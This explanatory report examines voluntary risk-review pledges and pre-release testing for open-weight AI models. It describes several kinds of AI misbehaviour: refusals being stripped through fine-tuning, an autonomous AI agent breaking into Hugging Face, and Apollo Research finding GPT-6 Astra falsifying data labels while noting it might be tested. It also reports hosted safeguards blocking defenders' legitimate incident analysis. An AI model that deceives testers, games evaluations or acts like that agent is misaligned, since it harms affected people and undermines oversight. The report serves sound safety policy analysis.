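# Voluntary Risk Review of Open-Weight AI Releases: What Developers Promise, Who Checks, and What Could Bind Them

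## What is an open-weight release, and why must review come first?

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a trained AI model's weights so that anyone may download, run and alter the model. The weights are the numbers, often billions and sometimes trillions of them, that training adjusts until the model turns an input such as a question into a useful output. Amazon released its model Ergo this way on 1 December 2026. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, as Hedlin noted in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are closed, which means that each company keeps the weights on servers it controls and customers send requests to those servers.

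Developers that publish weights increasingly say they look for dangers first and widen access in steps. How much those promises matter depends on what the developer can no longer control after a release.

### Open weights, open source and the range of access

An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, though it is often called that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, also has one for AI. It requires the weights, the training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with that information about its training data. Licences can fall short of open source too. Kimi K3's licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the model, but TechInformed reported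 that some businesses selling access to it must first sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.

The missing data matters for safety because an outsider who has only the weights can test and change the model, but cannot easily find out what it learned from or whether the developer kept dangerous material out. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers' published documentation often omits how much data they filtered.

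There are also many options between a closed model and a public download. A developer can offer a chat website, an API (an interface through which other companies' software sends requests), or hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train the model further on their own data while the weights stay on the developer's servers. It can also give the weights to vetted researchers only. With the first three options, every computation runs on machines the developer controls, so the developer can log, filter or refuse it. The developer loses that control over any copy of the weights that leaves its servers.

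### What the developer gives up

No developer can recall weights it has published. A site such as Hugging Face, where developers post models, can take the files down, but people who already have them can share them by other routes, according to a 2024 report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. The French company Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of its closed model GPT-4o after an update turned out to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. It could not have recalled gpt-oss-120b in this way, because it had published that model's weights.

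Taking a model down still slows its spread, as the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) points out in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. Very large models are also more likely to run in commercial data centres, which can be sent legal takedown requests. But takedowns only slow the spread of new copies, and existing copies keep working.

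Anyone running an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards. Some safeguards, such as input and output filters, sit outside the model and can be left off. Others are refusals trained into the weights, which further training can remove. UK AISI's researchers found that even techniques meant to make refusals resist tampering fail within minutes of additional training. Users of closed models also find prompts that bypass safeguards, and some customers have removed safeguards through hosted fine-tuning, but the developer can at least notice and fix these weaknesses.

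Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo than defences added after training, because a user has to teach the model something it never learned. UK AISI, working with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found it more than ten times as effective as those defences against hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether this can work for hacking, because attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge.

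The developer also loses sight of what people do with the model. A company that runs a hosted service can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts. A downloaded model runs on the user's own computer or on rented servers, and the developer receives no information about its use. Casper and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b at over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, which is a rough indication of how widely the model has spread but not of how people use it. Because the developer can't see that use, a lack of reported harm after an open release is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a hosted model.

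### One model, many copies

Suppose a developer posts a model on Hugging Face. A company downloads it, stores its weights less precisely so it runs on cheaper hardware, fine-tunes it on text in a language the original handled badly, and uploads the result under a new name. Someone else merges that version with a different model and uploads the result. A third person trains the merged model to stop refusing requests and posts that version too. The original developer has approved none of these versions and may not know they exist.

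Now the developer finds a serious flaw in the original model and deletes that model. The modified copies may all still have the flaw, and the people using them may never hear about it. The licence may forbid some of what they do, but NTIA noted that such restrictions can be hard to enforce. The third person in the story is realistic, since Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that users have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They add that long chains of modification, often across several countries, make it harder to tell who is accountable for harm and give more people a chance to add hidden harmful behaviour.

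This is why review has to come first. The developer of a closed model can treat the early weeks of a release as part of the testing and pull back if something goes wrong, but an open-weight developer has to find the problem while it still holds the only copy. NTIA identified one reason this is difficult. Most research on what models can do uses models that are already out, so evidence strong enough to justify holding back a model may turn up only after its release. A pre-release review therefore has to be partly a forecast. It has to cover what the model could do once someone has stripped its safeguards, and how much that adds to what people can already do with existing tools.

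### What openness is good for

Open-weight releases have substantial benefits. Outside researchers can examine an open model's internals, repeat one another's experiments and look for faults without asking the developer's permission. Casper and colleagues cite the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, whose release allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Some of UK AISI's safety research also needs access to weights.

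Local control is another benefit. A hospital or bank can run an open model on its own machines without sending confidential records to an AI company. It can adapt the model to its own work, and no supplier can change the model or withdraw it without warning. Some open models are small enough to run without an internet connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who, with no signal, point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis.

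Open-weight models also compete with closed ones. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten most used in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. Open-weight models are often cheap to use. When UK AISI tested models on long simulated cyberattacks, a run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, which got about as far.

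Open models can also help defenders. In July 2026, Hugging Face used one to analyse a break-in that, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system carried out from start to finish. The company's security staff first tried hosted frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the material because they could not distinguish responding to an attack from launching one, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported. The staff then completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own infrastructure.

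It is a good example, though it does not show that defenders always need open weights. The obstacle was a filter, and a provider can relax its filters for defenders it has vetted. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to its closed model Claude Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But this access has to be arranged before the attack, and the provider decides who gets it.

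### How far behind are open models?

Open models are only months behind closed ones, which leaves little time to see what a given level of ability leads to before open models reach it. Reviewing them would be less urgent if the gap were years.

The most careful estimate for hacking is UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, which puts leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and tested them on simulated company networks. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier. On a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. For open models from the first nine months of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten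 months.

The evidence for this trend has limits. UK AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. The estimate also did not settle whether open models would soon match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. Later that July, UK AISI and its US government counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). By October, the research group Epoch AI had put the best open model six to seven months behind on its own cyber index (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). So the gap may not be shrinking steadily.

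The gap looks smaller across abilities in general. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures count only models the public can use, and the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

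An average also hides a lot of variation, as shown by a comparison table that Amazon's Frontier Model Research team published with Ergo. On DeepSWE, a public test of software engineering, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75.2. But the best open model scored 35.7 against Fable 5.2's 70.2 on Terminal-Bench Science, and 20.5 against 72.6 on Ultra Long Horizon, an internal Amazon test. Amazon has a product to promote and ran many of the tests itself, but the last two results hardly make it look good.

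Even the widest of those gaps may reflect only a short lag. On Ultra Long Horizon, the previous generation of closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 7.3 and 5.7, well below Ergo. Closed models covered most of that distance in a single generation, so a large difference in points should not reassure a reviewer much.

### What makes a promise worth something

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a developer that no law required it to make. Two kinds are very common for open-weight models. A developer may promise layered review, a series of checks before release, such as its own tests, then tests by outsiders, then a decision by senior management. Or it may promise staged access, opening the model up in steps so that there is time to spot problems before the weights are released. Either promise is enforceable if someone other than the developer can make the developer keep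 it or penalize the developer for breaking it.

Three questions help in judging any such promise, and a promise can do well on one and fail the others.

- **Is it specific?** "We will assess risks responsibly" rules out almost nothing. "We will not publish the weights if a fine-tuned copy passes this test" gives a stop condition, a result fixed in advance that halts the release.
- **Can anyone see a breach?** A precise threshold is of little use to outsiders if only the developer ever sees the test results.
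- **Does a breach cost anything?** Everyone may know that a company broke its word, and the company may lose no customers, money or legal standing over it.

In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Outsiders could check whether Z.ai waited the full two weeks, but they could not learn from the delay alone what result would have stopped the release.

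After a developer publishes a model's weights, a fine or lawsuit may punish the developer, but copies of the weights stay in circulation. The threat of a penalty can prevent harm only if the developer takes it seriously enough to withhold the weights.

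## What have developers promised?

AI developers have signed several joint safety pledges since 2023. Many have also published safety frameworks, which set out the risks a company tests for and what it will do if a model fails. The American and international pledges do not specify when a developer should withhold a model's weights. The Seoul commitments of 2024 come closest, because their signatories promised not to release a model if they could not reduce its risks to an acceptable level.

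### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. Eight more, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

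The companies promised to have staff and outside experts red-team their models, which means deliberately attacking or misusing them to find weaknesses. This testing would cover biological, chemical and cyber risks, among others. The companies also promised to protect their model weights from theft and to publish a report on each significant new model.

These promises covered only some models, and the test for inclusion changed between July and September. The July version covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" (quoted in Ee and O’Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). An open model a few months behind the best closed models would not meet that test, however dangerous it was. The version for the September signatories, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, uses the company's own most advanced model as the comparison. That test includes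 an open-weight developer's strongest new model even if its rivals are ahead, but still leaves out a smaller model that is weaker overall yet better at, say, biology.

Companies promised to protect "proprietary and unreleased" weights by limiting which staff could access them, watching for insider threats and storing them securely, to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release". A company that chooses to publish its weights has sanctioned the release, so this promise does not prevent it from doing so.

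The White House's announcement went slightly further. The companies agreed that weights should be released "only when intended" and after they had considered the security risks. But Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the announcement gave no details on how a company should decide whether to release them. At the time, Meta had published some of its most advanced models, while most of the other six companies were reluctant to publish theirs.

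The commitments also did little to link a model's testing to the decision to release it. Companies had to report on adversarial tests of a model's "fitness for deployment", but no test result would oblige them to call a model unfit. Ee and O'Brien noted that nobody had to brief senior staff on the results before a launch decision. Nor did outside experts have to test the final version rather than an earlier one that might change during training. The lack of a required final-version test is more serious for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

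The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The text has no procedure for withdrawing earlier.

### Seoul and China in 2024

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The signatories, which included France's Mistral and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), were more international than those of the White House commitments, and several published model weights.

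The main advance over 2023 was that each company promised to set a risk threshold in advance and explain how it would keep its models below it. If safeguards could not do so, the company would not develop or deploy the model. This is a stop condition, at least in outline, and it covers open-weight releases because publishing weights is a way of deploying a model. But the company chooses the threshold, measures the risk and judges whether its safeguards are good enough.

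The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains the logic behind such promises, which is that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place. If a hosted model could guide a novice through making a chemical weapon, for example, its developer might meet the promise with a filter that blocks such conversations. Users can remove that safeguard from a model whose weights anyone can download, so the only effective safeguard may be to keep the weights private or to make sure the model never learned the dangerous material. The Seoul signatories did not spell this out. Their text mentions security for unreleased weights, as the White House's does, but has no separate rule for publishing them.

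The Seoul commitments also apply only to "frontier" models, meaning those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. It is unclear whether this definition covers an open model that is a few months behind the most advanced. A developer could say in good faith that its model only does what others already do, and so falls outside the pledge.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments under the AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry body. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams, red-team their models and be more open about their safety practices. The pledge matters for open-weight models mainly because DeepSeek signed it. DeepSeek had not signed in Seoul, and a month later it released R1, which became one of the best-known open-weight models.

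### Promises in companies' own frameworks

The Seoul signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks in time for the next summit, in France in February 2025. When METR compared the frameworks, it counted twelve companies that had published one. The frameworks are usually more specific than the joint pledges, and the early 2025 versions show three ways a company can promise to hold a model back.

Meta released its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, when it was publishing the weights of its main models. If a model would significantly help someone towards a catastrophic attack, Meta promised not to release it and to limit access to a core research team. If a model would "uniquely" enable such an attack and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta promised to stop developing it.

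The word "uniquely" makes the promise depend on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. This is reasonable, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already on Hugging Face. But it also means that a rival's careless release can lift the restriction, even though Meta's model is as dangerous as before.

Amazon took a different approach in its framework from the same month, promising not to deploy a model that crossed its risk thresholds unless it had appropriate safeguards. For a hosted model, those could be filters and monitoring. For a downloadable model, the strength of the promise depends on whether Amazon would count a safeguard that users can quickly remove. If it would, Amazon could publish a dangerous model without breaking its promise.

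In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI promised to have safeguards in place before deploying a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology. But it said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This is more candid than most pledges, which include no procedure for relaxing them, and the public notice would at least let outsiders see the change. An open release by a competitor is an obvious case in which OpenAI could use the clause.

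A company can also rewrite its framework. Meta has since issued an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, now in its second version. Anyone judging whether a company kept its promises therefore needs to know which version was in force when it published the weights.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The most prominent current pledge is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, from 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it after a White House meeting, as did six technology executives: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). The meeting followed the break-in at Hugging Face and calls from several AI executives to slow down. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* reproduces images of the document that Trump posted on Truth Social.

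Each company promised what the document calls "four layers of controls and audits". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes them at length:

1. Internal controls, which monitor a model's abilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
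2. An internal team, which makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, which assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

This is a fairly full form of layered review, and the outside auditor and the board committee go beyond what companies promised in 2023. But suppose Meta wants to publish the weights of a new model, and its staff's tests show that the model is extremely good at hacking. The internal team confirms that the tests ran properly, the outside auditor agrees, and the board committee reads the report. Every layer has worked, but Meta can still publish the weights. The auditor assesses the company's controls and has no say over whether the model is safe to release.

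The four layers do not define what counts as a problem that Meta must fix under the pledge, or how serious a problem must be to delay a release. A sensible reading would include dangerous abilities. The layers also do not require Meta to tell the government or the public what the auditor found.

The pledge is also hard to apply after a company has published weights. A company cannot monitor a model "during training and deployment" if the model is running on someone else's computer, or ensure that this copy does not hack anything. If "deployment" includes downloaded copies, no signatory can publish the weights of a frontier model and keep its promise. If it means only the company's own services, the duty to monitor ends when the company loses control of the model. Meta and Nvidia had signed a public letter in defence of open weights two months earlier, so they presumably intend the narrower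 meaning.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the signatories announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A company that breaks the pledge may face criticism but no penalty under the pledge itself. Trump praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen among developers and said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies for misleading the public. Zuckerberg called the agreement "a start".

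In December, the administration's AI task force added deadlines for the four layers, the last on 31 January 2027, but nobody has said what happens to a company that misses one (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

The pledge also lacks signatures from many of the companies that matter most for open weights, including Moonshot, Amazon and Z.ai. Moonshot and Amazon publish the leading Chinese and American open models.

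### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, are much more general. King Charles III had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts discussions on international affairs, then developed the text in confidential talks with them, according to *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026).

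Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all ten principles. The two most relevant to a release are "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable". One developer could cite prudence as a reason to keep its weights private, while another could cite unaccountable power as a reason to publish them, since open models leave customers less dependent on a handful of companies. Both would have a point, and the headline principles don't mention weights or offer a way to choose between the two arguments.

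Each principle also has some practical implications. One is that anyone affected by a very serious decision involving AI, for instance in medicine or the courts, should be able to appeal to a person. With an open-weight model, the hospital or court that runs it would have to provide that appeal, because the developer is not involved.

It is not entirely clear who has promised to follow the principles. Ditchley (2026) says that people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon took part in the work, but does not list signatories. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) similarly describes guidelines "developed with" the companies. But LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls several of them signatories. Helping to draft a text is a weaker commitment than signing it, so a critic who wants to hold Amazon to the principles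 should first find out whether it signed.

Ditchley's stated aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system", and Thesis9 notes that there are no penalties and no organisation to check compliance. Thesis9 argues that the principles may still be useful because journalists and politicians can quote them against a company that behaves differently. That works best when the contradiction is obvious, and few open releases would obviously contradict "prudence".

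### What the July 2026 letter asks for

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter of 24 July with 25 signatories. Some, such as Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and Nvidia, publish models. Others are investors, software companies or industry groups, including Andreessen Horowitz, Box and the Linux Foundation. Hugging Face also signed.

The letter does not commit its signatories to review a release, test a model before publishing it, share results with anyone or hold anything back. Their requests are all addressed to policymakers. They ask for more computing power for startups and researchers, and for public investment in shared datasets, tools and ways of evaluating models. They also ask governments to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to distinguish legitimate distillation, using one model's outputs to help train another, from the unlawful extraction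 of value from closed models.

The signatories acknowledge the main danger, which is that released weights are beyond the developer's control and modified versions "are difficult to trace or reverse". They respond that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that closed models can also fail or be broken into. They argue that many outside researchers will find and fix weaknesses that a single company would miss.

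That last argument has some merit, but outsiders can usually examine the weights only after publication, when their findings can improve the next model and help people defend against the current one. The signatories also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This is reasonable for a product that a company can recall, but with open weights, which can't be recalled, the evidence needed to justify a restriction would come too late for the restriction to prevent the harm.

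The letter is a piece of lobbying, not a full statement of what its signatories are willing to do. Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia had all made safety promises elsewhere by signing both the White House and the Seoul commitments. But signing the letter is not evidence that a company reviews its releases.

### The texts side by side

The table compares the 2023 and Seoul commitments with the three joint texts of 2026.

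| Text | Who signed | What triggers a duty | What signatories must do | Who is told | How to leave | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Seven companies in July, eight more in September | A major public release of a model stronger than the industry's best (July) or the company's own best (September) | Red-team the model, protect unreleased weights, publish a report | The public, through reports; other companies and governments, through information sharing | No procedure; meant to last until similar regulation takes effect | Release "only when intended", in the announcement; no rule for deciding |
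| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Sixteen companies, then four more | Developing or deploying a frontier model | Set risk thresholds; do not deploy if safeguards cannot keep risk below them | The public, with exceptions; governments, as appropriate | No procedure | Security for unreleased weights only |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and President Trump | Training or deploying a frontier model | Run internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside audit and a board committee | The board committee | No procedure in the four layers | Not in the four layers |
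| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Disputed; at least six large companies took part | None | Nothing specific; the principles are a guide for judging choices | Nobody | Not applicable | Not in the ten headline principles |
| Open-weights letter, July 2026 | 25 companies, investors and industry groups | None | Nothing; the letter makes requests to policymakers | Not applicable | Not applicable | The whole subject |

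Only the Seoul commitments tie the result of a risk assessment to a decision not to deploy. Z.ai signed them but none of the other texts. The newer Joint Commitment provides better checks on a company's work, through an outside auditor and a board committee, but sets no threshold for them to check against. A developer that followed both would have most of a decent release procedure, with a limit fixed in advance and someone outside the product team to judge whether the model had crossed it. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia have signed both. Neither text specifies how a limit applies to a model that anyone can modify.

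### How a few words change what a company owes

Much of what a signatory owes depends on short qualifying phrases. Here are three that matter for open weights.

In the 2023 text, companies promised to pay significant attention to biological, cyber and other risks "where relevant to the model’s capabilities and use case". A company that builds a model to help programmers might decide that biology is irrelevant to its use case and skip those tests. That could be defensible for a hosted coding assistant, since the company can see what customers do and step in. But once the weights are public, the company no longer decides the use case, and someone can fine-tune the coding model on biology papers. Without the words "and use case", the company would have to test for whatever the model was capable of.

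The companies also promised to work closely with governments, civil society and academia "as appropriate". That wording lets each company judge what is appropriate, so outsiders would struggle to show that a company had broken the promise, even if it spoke to no government before publishing its weights.

The Seoul signatories promised to be "appropriately transparent to external actors, including governments", according to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*. Under this wording, a company could send a two-page summary after a release and claim to have complied. If companies had instead promised to send all test results to their home governments thirty days before publishing any weights, officials could tell whether they had complied and would still have time to object.

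Some qualifications have good reasons. In the 2023 text, companies agreed to publish their safety tests, but for dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". A detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could be dangerous. But the same words would also let a company withhold an embarrassing result. A better version would let the company withhold the details from the public but require it to show them to a named outside body before publishing the weights.

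## How is a model reviewed before its weights are published?

A thorough review before an open-weight release has six steps. The developer works out who might misuse the model, tests what it can do, tests it again with its safeguards removed, brings in outside testers, compares it with models people can already download, and then decides whether to publish. Few developers go this far. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, found that only one of 37 families of open-weight models met all four evaluation approaches they propose.

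Two reviews show how the layers work in practice. OpenAI reviewed gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025 and published a detailed study of its worst-case tests. Thinking Machines, an American company led by Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026 and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, on 30 July. The company is betting that businesses want a model they can customise, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It therefore expects customers to fine-tune Inkling, so a review has to consider what fine-tuning could add.

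### Threat scenarios

A threat scenario describes who might misuse a model, what they want to do and what resources they have. It determines which tests are worth running. Testers worried about a lone beginner need to know whether the model can explain the basics and correct simple mistakes, while those worried about a well-funded laboratory need to know whether it saves experts time.

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that developers often leave these assumptions unstated or change them from one test to the next. Zhang proposes writing them down before testing starts, much as medical researchers register a trial's analysis in advance. Each imagined attacker would be rated on six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

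In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) described the attacker they assumed for gpt-oss as having strong machine-learning skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing. This attacker could train gpt-oss a good deal further but could not build a similar model from scratch.

That covers many attackers, but not every route to a dangerous model. METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's methods, describes a case that OpenAI's threat model did not cover. A biology start-up could do major retraining and publish the new weights, and someone with no money or expertise could then download them.

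Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that ordinary users can download versions of a model from which a professional team has removed the safeguards. Asking what a beginner might be able to download a few months after the release is therefore more useful than asking what a beginner could do to the weights.

### Internal capability tests

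The developer's own staff usually run the first tests. Thinking Machines describes three tracks for Inkling in Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*:

- **Dangerous knowledge and skills.** These tests covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They measured what Inkling knew and whether it could apply that knowledge in realistic settings.
- **General misuse.** Staff made direct requests for harmful content and also tested Inkling's behaviour when it worked as an agent with access to tools.
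- **Harmful content in different media.** Staff gave Inkling text, images and audio in 17 languages. They paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, so a model could not do well by refusing everything.

Thinking Machines reported that Inkling's results were in line with other open-weight models' on all three tracks, but its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives safety scores only for tests of refusals. On the harmful requests in one of these tests, FORTRESS, Inkling scored 78.0% and the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.0%. The card has no scores for the weapons or hacking tests, so readers can't tell how much Inkling could help someone who has removed its refusals.

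Testing only the released version of an open-weight model can seriously understate what it can be made to do, as one of OpenAI's biology tests shows. The test asks about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20%. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, so that score alone would have made the model look harmless. After Wallace and colleagues trained away the refusals and trained it further in biology, it beat the experts.

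Capability tests also measure danger only indirectly. Most of the biology tests for gpt-oss used harmless questions about laboratory work, because researchers cannot safely have people try to make a weapon with a model's help. A low score may also mean that the testers failed to bring out the model's full abilities. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

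### Worst-case testing

Worst-case testing measures what a model can do after a hostile user has altered it. The gpt-oss study is the main precedent, and Thinking Machines credits OpenAI with the approach.

Wallace and colleagues first trained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without damaging its other abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. One version had extra training in biology and in using a web browser, and another was trained on 264 problems from hacking competitions.

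The researchers compared the altered versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" level in its safety framework. A model reaches High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. How far o3 fell below that level mattered because OpenAI had just begun to treat another of its closed products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

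The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that. On four other tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. It scored three to five points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1.

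Extra training made little difference to gpt-oss's hacking ability. Scores on professional-level competition problems rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level set. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

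Those results are reassuring about gpt-oss but not about later models. Most of its failures at hacking came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and stopping too early. Newer open models such as Kimi K3 can already make substantial progress in a simulated network attack.

Worst-case tests can also show whether a safeguard has worked. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology material in gpt-oss's training data. To measure the effect, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in this way. The two did about equally well in biology, so the reduction seems to have achieved little. Casper and colleagues contrast this with studies in which filtering greatly reduced a model's dangerous knowledge, and suggest that success may depend on how developers filter the data.

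The term "worst case" slightly overstates what the study found, which was the worst that one team could produce with the data and tools it had. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple. They also did not try to restore the biology material that OpenAI had removed. Attackers can keep working on the same weights for years, with techniques that did not exist when the developer ran its tests.

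Thinking Machines ran a narrower version of this test. It trained copies of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then repeated its weapons and hacking tests. It reported that the copies gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company calls this a study of worst-case capabilities, but it describes only removing refusals, not the extra training in biology or hacking that OpenAI tried.

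That omission may not matter much in biology, where most of gpt-oss's improvement came from removing refusals and from better use of the web browser. It may matter more in hacking, because gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's hacking tests. If Inkling behaves the same way, removing its refusals would reveal nothing new about how well it can hack. Thinking Machines also promotes Inkling as a model to fine-tune, so some customers may well train it for security work.

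### Outside testing

Four organisations tested Inkling before its release, each with its own remit:

- **Scale AI**, which supplies training data and evaluations, looked for ways to make Inkling break Thinking Machines' rules for its behaviour.
- **Handshake AI** tested conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
- **FAR.AI**, a safety research nonprofit, tested for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
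- **Apollo Research**, which studies deception by AI models, looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that Inkling knew it was in a test.

Thinking Machines says the testers did not find abilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow. It also says those who examined safeguards did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker than those of other open models. The company's summary covers four different pieces of work, but does not mention how long each organisation had or whether FAR.AI tested a copy without refusals. Apollo Research publishes short accounts of many of its assessments in *A Science of Scheming*, but none covers Inkling.

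Such details can change what a result means. When Apollo Research tested OpenAI's closed model GPT-6 Astra, the model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41–51% of samples, Astra also mentioned that it might be in a test, and Apollo had only three days for the work. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, so a summary that reported only "low rates of misbehaviour" would have been accurate but misleading.

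Outsiders can also review a developer's methods without running tests themselves. METR did this for gpt-oss and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI counted as adopted. METR asked for further checks on the test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, an earlier version of which had overstated models' performance. As a result, OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version.

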